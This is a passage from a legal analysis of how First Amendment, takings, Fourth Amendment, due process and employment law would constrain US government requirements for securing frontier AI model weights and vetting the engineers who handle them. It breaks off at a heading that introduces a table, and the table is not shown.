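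Judge Robert Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction on March 26, after his offer of mediation by a panel that would have included weapons scientists and journalists failed to settle the case. In his opinion, which Open Casebook reprints, he acknowledged that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement" and that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide. But he thought it could save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from approaches that do not work. He reasoned that wrongly barring publication would seriously infringe the magazine's rights, while wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war.

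Warren gave three reasons for not following the Pentagon Papers decision. Those papers described events at least three years old, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no statute like the Atomic Energy Act had been involved. He called the statute the most vital difference. But two days later, he wrote in his formal conclusions of law that he could have issued the injunction without the statute.

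The magazine appealed, but in September another Madison publication, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, which had blocked the article for about six months.

Warren's reasoning about time would help a government that wanted to suppress AI research. Officials could say that a published training method would save a rival state months of work, much as Morland's article might have saved a would-be nuclear power from dead ends. But a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Everyone in the case also knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas a training method causes harm only if a rival adopts it, trains a dangerous model and then uses that model. Mark and Scher conclude that courts would uphold a ban on publishing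 AI research only with hard evidence of danger, because no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks.

### When code counts as speech

A ban on releasing weights raises a different question, because it is unclear whether a file of numbers is speech. The nearest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and export rules required him to get the State Department's permission before sharing it. The department refused, and he sued.

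A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999, reasoning that cryptographers use source code, the text that programmers write and read, to express scientific ideas to each other. Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government settled before they ruled. *Bernstein* therefore has no legal force, though courts and technology companies still cite it often.

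Two other appeals courts took up the question soon afterward. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which concerned a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs, the Second Circuit extended protection to object code, the form a computer runs, at least when one programmer shares it with another. The court still upheld a ban on distributing the program, because the law was aimed at what the code did and passed intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not restrict much more speech than necessary.

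The newest decision involves Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make an untraceable pistol. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), the company kept operating after settling an earlier dispute, and in 2018 New Jersey's attorney general told it to stop. The state then made it a crime to give such files to residents who are not licensed gun manufacturers.

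Defense Distributed lost its challenge in the Third Circuit in February 2026. Writing for a unanimous panel in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Cheryl Krause rejected the idea that all code is speech. A person who claims protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Krause told courts to consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates. Defense Distributed had not supplied these facts and had declined a chance to add them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling nonetheless improves technology companies' chances of winning protection for code that judges find expressive.

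Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code needs any further sign of expressiveness to qualify. In its petition, the company says the Third Circuit created an acknowledged split among the appeals courts (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Supreme Court docket (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). The justices have not yet said whether they will hear the case.

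### Whether weights are speech

The weights of a closed model would have a weak claim to First Amendment protection under Krause's test, because the developer loads them onto chips and does not show them to anyone outside the company. Rozenshtein argues that even a skilled engineer cannot read weights, whereas anyone with basic Python can follow the source code of a small model. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also argues against protection.

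Mark and Scher distinguish weights from training algorithms. Engineers write algorithms as text, discuss them and learn similar ones in graduate courses, so the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms, though perhaps less strongly in a company than in a university. Weights instruct a machine, which makes them more like object code.

The comparison with object code supports their conclusion less than they suggest. They write that the Ninth Circuit refused to treat object code as speech in *Bernstein*, but, as Krause points out, the court expressed no opinion because it had received no evidence about how people use object code to communicate. *Corley* protected some object code. A researcher who publishes weights so that other researchers can study them has a stronger free speech claim than a company that only stores them, and that claim will get stronger as scientists get better at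 interpreting what is inside a model.

If Mark and Scher are right, the government can restrict a model's file more easily than the method used to train it. Restricting the file helps against a thief who wants to run the model immediately, but it helps less against a rival with enough computing power to train its own model using a published method.

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, by the lawyer Paradis (2024), makes the best case for protecting weights. It reverses the ranking, giving weights a stronger claim to protection than algorithms. Paradis argues that algorithms are mostly instructions, which courts have long let the government restrict when they are for things like making drugs or evading taxes, while weights are data that represent an enormous collection of human speech. People choose what goes into that collection,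 and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated the curation of other people's speech as expression.

Paradis also argues that the First Amendment protects weights even though nobody can read them, just as it protects the music on a compact disc even though nobody can read the pits. On this view, a law aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

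The compact disc is a good counterexample to the claim that speech must be readable in raw form. But a disc player plays a song that someone recorded, while a model produces sentences that its developers never wrote. The curation argument is stronger, because if Congress told developers which texts to train on, it would interfere with something close to an editor's judgment. A rule about who may copy the finished model file would not interfere with that judgment, so even a court that agreed with Paradis could uphold safekeeping duties fairly easily.

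### The answers a model gives

Some critics of AI safety laws base their First Amendment argument on the model's answers rather than its weights. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a Lawfare article by three law professors who disagree about the merits of one such law, calls both arguments weak.

Courts have only begun to consider whether the First Amendment protects AI output. In a 2025 case described in FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the mother of a teenager who died by suicide sued the maker of a chatbot he had used. The judge let the case proceed and said she was "not prepared to hold" that a model's output is speech. She allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment rights, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*, and the parties settled in January 2026 without an appeal. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the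 First Amendment?* (2025) contrasts her doubts with a Georgia state ruling that leaned toward treating output as expressive. The issue has since come up in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, in which a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Users may have a better claim than developers. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies mainly on the public's right to receive information, which does not depend on a human speaker. Salib, a law professor, argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, comparing them to a child's words, which are not the parents' expression. But Salib accepts that courts should apply a milder form of review when the government restricts tools people use to speak or listen.

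Free speech limits give a developer little argument against having to guard its weights, since customers get the same answers from a well-protected model. They matter more when the government cuts off access, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June. EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, argues that those export controls raise the same concerns as the old encryption rules. It also says that other models were already catching up with Anthropic's. If so, a ban on one company's models improves security less, and the government would find it harder to justify the burden on users.

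By contrast, a ban on publishing weights has little effect on most users, because they don't need the weights file. Rozenshtein sees two exceptions: some people may be unable to use a model without its weights, and someone might publish weights to protest regulation. In the second case, the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

### People who signed a secrecy agreement

Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book in 1977 about the fall of Saigon. He had signed an agreement not to publish anything about the agency without its approval, but he did not ask for it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 and gave the government all his profits from the book. The government had conceded, for purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information.

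The same reasoning supports the nondisclosure agreements that cleared employees sign. The employee accepts a position of trust, receives the government's secrets and promises silence in return. The Court added that the CIA could have imposed reasonable limits on its employees even without a written promise, so the limits were justified by the employment relationship as well as the agreement.

An engineer at a frontier developer with no classified contract has neither signed a secrecy agreement with the government nor received classified information from it. The engineer may have signed a confidentiality agreement with the company, but the company can waive it, and the government is not a party to it. Congress could order every developer's staff to sign a secrecy agreement with the government, but a court would probably not treat it like the agreement Snepp accepted, because the staff would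 have to sign to keep private jobs working on private information.

Such agreements also would not bind outsiders. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected people who disclosed a recording of union leaders discussing strategy, even though someone else had intercepted the call illegally. A journalist who received leaked research on a dangerous model could rely on that case if the research concerned a public issue and the journalist had no part in the leak.

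### How courts weigh national security

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would in effect ban TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress could justify the law by the risk that the Chinese government would obtain users' personal data, without reference to what anyone said on the app. The justices gave considerable weight to Congress's predictions about that risk and did not require proof that China had already misused the data.

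A statute against the theft of weights would also aim to keep valuable data from a foreign government, and it would burden speech far less than closing a popular app. Developers could point out that the Court called its ruling narrow and relied on TikTok's foreign control, and most American AI companies are not under foreign control. They could also say that the Court was deferring to Congress, which had passed a specific law after long debate. A court might defer less to a letter from a cabinet secretary.

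The government could also rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which Mark and Scher cite. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups, without requiring the government to prove that an attack was imminent. Both cases support a ban on transferring model weights to a hostile state much more strongly than a ban on publishing research to everyone.

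If Congress required a license to publish weights, it would also need to provide fair procedures in case a court treated the weights as speech. Mark and Scher list clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Current export law is a poor model because it limits court review.

### How each duty would fare

These ratings cover only free speech challenges and assume that Congress has clearly authorized the duty.

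| Duty | Chance of surviving | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Locks, encryption, isolated networks, access logs | Very good | Nobody loses the ability to speak |
| Confidential reports to the government about thefts and suspicious contacts | Good | The company must state facts, not endorse a view |
| Ban on transferring weights to hostile states | Good | *TikTok* and *Holder* favor measures against specific foreign threats |
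| Ban on publishing the most dangerous weights | Fair to good | Weights are mainly functional, but the Supreme Court may soon take up the status of code |
| Ban on offering a model to the public | Uncertain | Users can claim a right to receive its answers |
| Ban on publishing a specific weapon design produced with AI | Fair | *The Progressive* supports it, but no appeals court has |
| General ban on publishing AI training research | Poor | It is a classic prior restraint, and the harm is indirect |

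Congress could reduce the risk by putting safekeeping duties and publication bans in separate sections, with a clause keeping each in force if a court strikes down the other. A developer that won the right to publish its research would still have to secure its model weights.

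## Property, inspection and the limits of presidential power

A duty to secure model weights raises few free speech problems, but it can conflict with other parts of the Constitution. Suppose the president orders every frontier developer to guard its weights to a set standard, admit federal inspectors, and get approval before each sale. A developer with no government contract refuses. It argues that the president had no power to issue the order, that the government is taking its property without paying, that the inspectors need a warrant, and that it never got a fair hearing. The argument about presidential power is by far the strongest if Congress has not authorized the order, but it mostly fails if Congress has.

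### The steel seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. A few hours before it was due to begin, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, because almost all weapons needed steel. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3 on June 2, 1952. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. He rejected the claim that a commander in chief could seize private property to stop a labor dispute from halting production, calling that "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities."

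Truman had more statutory support available than a president would have today. The government conceded that two laws allowed seizures under certain conditions, but it had not met them. One was the Defense Production Act, whose procedure the government called "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. Congress let the Act's requisition power expire the following year.

Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, excerpted in *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952), which describes three levels of presidential power:

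- The president's power is greatest when Congress has expressly or implicitly authorized the action.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" and can rely only on the office's own powers and any it shares with Congress.
- The president's power is weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress has expressed or implied.

A statute authorizing all three commands would put the AI order at the highest level of presidential power. Without one, the government would argue that the order falls in the twilight zone, because no law forbids it and Congress has not voted down the pending AI bills. The developer would argue that it falls at the lowest level. Black counted it against Truman that Congress had rejected an amendment allowing seizures in labor disputes in 1947. The developer has no rejected amendment to cite, but could argue that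 Congress deliberately chose narrower tools when it gave Commerce power over exports and told the Defense Department to write security terms for the AI it buys.

The developer would probably win even in the twilight zone, because the president would still need some constitutional power to tell a private company what to do with its own property. The president's best answer is that the order targets foreign spies. Jackson was willing to give the commander in chief wide latitude to use force against the outside world, but not to intervene in an economic struggle at home. A duty to keep out Chinese hackers is closer to foreign defense than intervening in a steel strike was, but a rule about which American customers may buy a chatbot is not.

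### How clearly Congress must speak

A president who wants to avoid Truman's mistake of acting without statutory authority will cite a statute, most likely an old one with broad wording. The courts must then decide whether that wording covers AI security.

Under the major questions doctrine, a broad phrase in a statute may not be enough to authorize a major policy. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and the agency relied on that phrase to shift electricity generation from coal toward gas, wind and solar. As Mark and Scher explain, the Supreme Court thought this would restructure the energy market and required "clear congressional authorization," which the agency did not have. Earlier that year, the Court had similarly found that a law on safe working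 conditions did not support a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people.

*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) also makes old statutes harder to use, because it ended judges' duty to defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. The Commerce Department would have trouble showing consistency if it based the sales rule on export law, since for years it told companies that using a cloud service was not an export.

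Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give officials discretion through words such as "appropriate," and judges then check mainly that the officials stayed within the limits of that discretion. The Defense Production Act's allocation clause contains the word "appropriate," but the government would have to persuade a court that guarding a file is a form of allocation.

Of the three commands, the approval rule would face the greatest risk under the major questions doctrine, because it would let an official decide whether products with hundreds of millions of users could stay on sale. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that a rule requiring approval would trigger the doctrine, and they note that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. Guards and inspections at about 15 companies would cost money but leave the AI market largely unchanged, so the government could call them ordinary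 regulation.

### The tariff ruling and national security

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not authorize tariffs. The act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" imports, among other things, and President Trump had used it to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. The majority pointed out that none of the nine verbs in the act's list of powers refers to taxing, and that no earlier president had used the act to impose a tariff.

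The six justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine, as Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) explains. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion that relied on the doctrine. Justice Elena Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case.

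The government had asked for an exception for emergencies and foreign affairs. Roberts refused, writing that there is "no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine," but his reasoning on foreign affairs was narrower. He relied on Congress's exclusive constitutional power to impose tariffs in peacetime, and he left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign relations. The three dissenters would have made an exception for foreign affairs.

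A president defending an order against foreign espionage could therefore hope for those three votes and would need two more. Kagan's group would not demand an unusually clear statement from Congress, but it would still expect the statute to authorize the order. Courts defer more to officials on national security, but mostly about how serious a threat is. After the tariff ruling, the president has little reason to expect the same deference about what a statute allows.

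The 1977 act covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A developer with a large foreign shareholder might qualify, but one with only American owners and customers would be a much harder case. The act's wording might otherwise seem to fit the AI order better than it fit tariffs, since its verbs include "investigate" and "direct and compel."

Lawyers disagreed about the act even before the ruling. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, written while President Biden's AI order was in force, lists it among the more promising existing powers, but concludes that a full oversight system would almost certainly need new legislation. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, think courts would probably reject any attempt to use the act to make American companies submit their models for government review. Ball and Frazier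 have the better argument on domestic sales. The act could more plausibly support an order blocking a particular deal between a developer and a foreign buyer.

### When the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, even if a statute clearly authorizes the taking. The clause does not usually stop a federal program, because the owner sues for money in the Court of Federal Claims while the program continues. Truman's lawyers argued that the steel companies should accept that remedy, but the Supreme Court doubted that they could recover compensation for an unlawful seizure.

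Some government actions count as takings almost automatically. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court found a taking in a program that made farmers hand over part of their raisin crop, 47 percent in one year, to keep prices up. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it reached the same result for a California rule that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But the Court said that the government may generally require access for safety inspections as a condition of a license or permit.

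Courts judge most other regulation under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They weigh how much money the owner loses, whether the rule upsets the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and how closely the government's action resembles an outright seizure. In that case, New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The owner sued and lost, largely because it could still run the station at a profit.

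Model weights are probably property under the Fifth Amendment. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that developers rely on trade secret law because weights come from a mathematical process and so lack the human author that copyright requires. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the amendment.

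Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret test data to get its pesticides approved, and the agency could use the data when it considered competitors' products. Whether this was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. If the statute guaranteed confidentiality at the time, the company could have a claim. Congress later changed the law to warn applicants how the agency might use their data, and a company that applied after that could not reasonably expect secrecy. Congress could give AI developers the same kind of warning before inspectors see their training methods.

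A developer would reply that selling its own product is not a benefit the government grants. The raisin farmers made that argument and won. But the Court distinguished them from Monsanto, which had received a permit to sell dangerous chemicals: "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A model that can find ways to break into power grids is more like a pesticide.

Courts have decided few cases on trade secrets and AI. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the judge accepted that dataset details could in theory be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too abstract. The case was on appeal in July, when the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief supported more transparency.

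Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, argues that a company in a new industry has little basis for expecting never to be regulated. If that is right, waiting weakens the government's position, because developers' expectations will become easier to defend as they invest more under the current rules.

The approval rule would do the most financial damage, but a ban on sales is often not a taking. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, including those owned before the law. Owners could still keep and display them. Similarly, a developer that was denied approval could still use its model internally. The University of Chicago Legal Forum's *TakeTok* describes TikTok's argument that the law forcing its sale or shutdown was a taking. A federal appeals court rejected that claim in December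 2024 because the owner could still sell the business.

The table gives rough estimates of when the government would have to pay, assuming a valid statute. It includes two demands that inspectors might add to the original order.

| Demand | Would the government owe compensation? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the weights | Almost certainly not | The company keeps the file and its secrecy |
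| Admit inspectors from time to time | Probably not | *Cedar Point* generally allows safety inspections tied to a license |
| Give officials a permanent office in the building | Possibly | This looks more like occupation, unless it is a reasonable license condition |
| Hand over a copy of the weights | Quite likely, unless the law sets terms in advance | The government would acquire the company's most valuable secret |
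| Wait for approval before selling a new model | Probably not | The company can still use the model, and a delay is not a total loss |
| Stop selling an existing model | Uncertain | The company invested and signed up customers under the old rules |

Congress should also provide a way to claim compensation. Musser notes that a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on disclosing tobacco ingredients partly because the law had no such procedure. The pesticide law sent compensation disputes to arbitration first, and the Supreme Court approved that approach.

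### Inspectors at the door

In September 1975 a federal safety inspector arrived at Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho, because its turn for inspection had come up. Nobody had complained about the company. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant and sent the inspector away. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held 5–3 that the Fourth Amendment entitled him to refuse, even though the workplace safety law appeared to allow inspections without a warrant.

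The warrant would not have been hard to get. An agency can get one by showing a judge a neutral plan for choosing which sites to inspect, without evidence that a particular company broke the law. It can apply without telling the owner, so inspectors can still arrive unannounced. Under a similar AI law, an agency could plan to inspect every large developer once a year and get a warrant for any that refused. The same rule would probably apply to inspections under the Defense Production Act if a company refused entry.

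Closely regulated industries are an exception to the warrant requirement. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search and set conditions for similar ones. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and warrantless inspections must be necessary for the rules to work. The law must also give owners notice of inspections and limit when, where and how widely officials may search.

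Frontier AI does not clearly qualify as a closely regulated industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down an ordinance that let police demand hotels' guest records on the spot. The Court said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels had long been subject to many rules, but the Court did not think hotels posed a clear and significant risk to the public.

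The government can make a stronger argument about risk for AI than Los Angeles could for hotels, but it lacks detailed federal rules for the industry. Congress could supply them, and *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mine inspections, suggests that they could be new. The Court noted there that a strict history test would exempt new and dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, from warrantless inspection. A licensing law with regular, limited inspections of weight storage might therefore qualify, though a vague right to search a developer's offices probably would not.

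Access logs would be easier to obtain than entry to a building. *Patel* requires only that a company have a chance to take its objections to a neutral decision maker before officials punish it for refusing to hand over its records. An agency could demand the logs by subpoena and order the company to preserve them while it objects.

### Notice and a hearing

Due process requirements depend partly on whether the government is making a general rule or judging one company. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court let Colorado raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver without hearing from each owner. Congress could similarly set a security standard for all large developers without giving each one a hearing. But if an official decides a particular company has failed the standard, that company should normally receive notice of the reasons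 and a chance to answer them.

Courts decide how much process a company should get by weighing its interest, the government's interest and the likelihood of a mistake. They also consider whether the company already holds a right it could lose. Mark and Scher cite *Bell v. Burson* (1971), in which the Supreme Court required a hearing before Georgia suspended the licenses of uninsured drivers involved in accidents. A developer has a similar claim if officials want to withdraw its approval, but a weaker one if it is still waiting for its first approval. Mark and Scher therefore advise Congress to state exactly when a developer acquires a right to sell, and suggest licenses that lapse unless renewed.

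In an emergency, officials can sometimes act first and hold the hearing later, as Chicago did when it seized spoiled food in a case the Supreme Court decided in 1908. The D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon could act first against Anthropic, but Judge Lin disagreed. She noted that right after acting, the department kept pursuing a contract with the company and said "we are very close here." If the government keeps negotiating with a supplier it calls dangerous, it will struggle to explain why it had no time for a hearing first.

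An order that targeted only one developer could also raise an equal-treatment problem. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court let a homeowner sue her village for demanding a 33-foot strip of land before connecting her to the water supply, when it had asked her neighbors for only 15 feet. Officials can usually defend singling out a developer if they can document a rational reason, such as a record of break-ins.

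### A standard the company cannot read

The order's "set standard" might be secret. Officials would have a good reason to hide parts of it, since spies who knew which attacks developers must stop could try others. But a company cannot follow a rule it has never seen, and in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012) the Supreme Court threw out penalties against broadcasters that had not received fair notice of what the rules prohibited.

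Courts accept secret evidence more readily than secret duties. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit considered President Obama's order that a Chinese-owned company give up its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. It held that the company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence. An AI regulator that followed this approach could tell a developer that its network was too easy to break into without revealing which intelligence source had reported the weakness.

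The closest case on a secret rule is *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006). John Gilmore refused to show identification at an airport and challenged the unpublished federal directive that required it. The Ninth Circuit read the directive privately and ruled against him, partly because airline staff had told him he had to show identification or submit to a more thorough search. A developer could not comply so easily with an undisclosed standard for its computer networks. It would need to know the technical requirements before it bought equipment, and certainly before officials fined it.

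Nuclear regulation offers a workable compromise. The people who design a nuclear plant's defenses know how many attackers it must be able to defeat, but the public does not. An AI regulator could similarly publish the basic duties and penalties, and give the sensitive details only to a few vetted employees at each developer. Each developer would also need a lawyer who could read those details, and if it challenged a penalty, a judge would need to be able to review them in private.

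President Trump's June 2026 framework relies on classified tests but avoids most of these problems because it is voluntary. If Congress made it compulsory, a developer could fall under it without knowing which test result triggered the decision. The agency would then need to tell each developer privately that its model was covered and explain enough of the result for the developer to dispute it.

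## Legal limits on vetting staff and restricting them by nationality

A rule about securing model weights would bind the developer, but much of the burden would fall on its engineers, who have their own legal rights. Under US employment law, a company can investigate its staff fairly thoroughly but has much less freedom to exclude people by nationality, unless a law, an executive order or a government contract requires it.

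### Investigating an engineer

Developers are already building up their own counterintelligence teams. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports such hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic. The legal limits on these teams depend partly on whether they investigate someone themselves or hire an outside firm.

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an employer that hires an outside firm for a background check to give the person a separate written notice and get their written permission. Before acting against the person because of the report, the employer must also give them a copy. The Act waives that last requirement for national security investigations, but only when a federal agency is deciding who may see classified information or investigating its loss. A developer checking who may handle its own model weights therefore cannot use the exemption.

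California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, adds further duties. The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to describe the nature and scope of the inquiry and let the person request the report, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. He said a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate." His concern is reasonable, since a foreign agent who read the report would learn what the company knew.

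California also bars most employers from asking about convictions before making a conditional job offer, and from checking credit for most jobs. Jobs with access to trade secrets are exempt from the credit rule, so a developer may look for debts that a foreign intelligence service could exploit. The conviction rule has an exception for checks that federal law requires, but a developer could use it only if Congress ordered the vetting.

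The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or even suggesting a lie-detector test, and from punishing someone for refusing one. Its defense and intelligence exemptions let the federal government test employees of Defense Department contractors, and of contractors to agencies such as the CIA and NSA, as part of intelligence or counterintelligence work, but the contractors may not give the tests themselves. Congress would have to add an exemption before the government could routinely test staff at a developer with no such contract.

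After a theft, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 lets a private employer ask an employee to take a polygraph test if the employee had access to the stolen property and the employer reasonably suspects the employee of involvement. California forbids employers to make the test a condition of keeping a job, so an engineer there could refuse.

Monitoring is easier to justify because federal wiretap law lets a company watch activity on its own systems if its employees have consented, and employers commonly ask for consent when people join. California companies must also tell staff what personal data they collect, and they generally may not demand access to personal social media accounts. Just Security recommends that developers record staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. A log of who opened which file would not show export-controlled information that a model produced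 on request.

A developer may also ask about foreign travel, business interests and contacts with foreign officials. US arms-export rules offer a model, since in some circumstances they let a company share technical data with foreign employees after screening them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties. Asking everyone with access to the weights the same questions is fairly safe legally. The main danger is in singling out some employees, such as those born in China, which risks a discrimination suit.

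### Citizenship and national origin

Federal law distinguishes citizenship, which is a legal status, from national origin, which is the country a person or their ancestors came from. Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, employers may not discriminate on either ground when they hire, recruit or fire.

The citizenship rule protects US citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum and recent permanent residents. Permanent residents lose the protection if they do not apply for naturalization within six months of becoming eligible. The rule does not protect holders of temporary work visas. Employers may prefer a US citizen over an equally qualified noncitizen, but this exception is narrow in a field where companies compete for particular people.

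The statute allows citizenship discrimination when a "law, regulation, or executive order" or a government contract requires it. It also allows discrimination that the attorney general finds essential for an employer to do business with a government agency, according to the text in the Justice Department's *INA* (2007). A developer that adopts a citizens-only policy on its own initiative cannot use these exceptions, however good its reasons. If Congress required the policy, the exception for complying with a law would apply.

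An executive order is a less certain defense, even though the statute mentions executive orders. If the president had no power to impose the order on a private company, the developer was not required to follow it and could be liable for doing so. A contract term would be safer, though it might justify restrictions only for work under that contract.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also forbids national-origin discrimination, and it covers assignments and promotions as well as hiring and firing. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that Title VII does not forbid citizenship discrimination in itself, but that an employer may not use citizenship as a pretext for excluding people of a particular national origin.

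Title VII's national security exception lets an employer reject an applicant or fire an employee who fails a security requirement for the job, if the requirement is part of a program under a federal statute or executive order. The exception does not mention classified information, so it could cover a federal vetting program for model weights. It could not cover a developer's private policy, and it would not excuse an employer that applied a federal requirement only to people of Chinese descent.

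### Employers that misread export rules

Several companies have turned away noncitizens because they thought export law required it. Export rules contain no hiring requirements, according to the Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024). The rules also count citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum as "U.S. persons," who can use controlled technology without a license.

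Honda Aircraft published at least 25 job postings in 2015 and 2016 that were open only to citizens or, in some cases, to citizens and permanent residents. It paid a $44,626 penalty in a 2019 settlement with the Justice Department.

General Motors had a legitimate reason to find out which new employees were US persons, but it demanded unexpired foreign passports from permanent residents and combined its export-control check with the separate check that every employer makes of a worker's permission to work. In 2023 it agreed to pay $365,000 and keep the two checks apart, the Justice Department announced. A developer that vets staff for access to model weights could easily make the same mistakes.

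The biggest case ended without a ruling on the discrimination claims. In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that from 2018 to 2022 it had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and had refused to hire them. The jobs ranged from rocket engineer to barista and dishwasher. SpaceX won an injunction that stopped the case after arguing that the system of administrative judges hearing it was unconstitutional. The department then dropped its complaint, and the judge dismissed it in February 2025, barring the department from bringing the same claims again, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants*.

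Since then the department has made combating discrimination against American workers a priority. The Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers* describes an August 2026 agreement in which OpenAI and a subsidiary agreed to pay $3.2 million over allegations that they had favored visa holders for fewer than ten jobs. The investigation found that OpenAI had required mailed paper applications and advertised jobs on the radio late at night. The current department may therefore be slow to pursue a developer that favors citizens. But rejected applicants can bring their own complaints if the department declines to act, and a later administration could revive the older approach.

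### Three engineers and one set of weights

A San Francisco lab with no government contract wants to keep three engineers away from its model weights: a Chinese national on an H-1B work visa, a refugee from Iran, and a US citizen who also holds Russian citizenship. The table gives rough estimates of the lab's legal position under three sets of rules.

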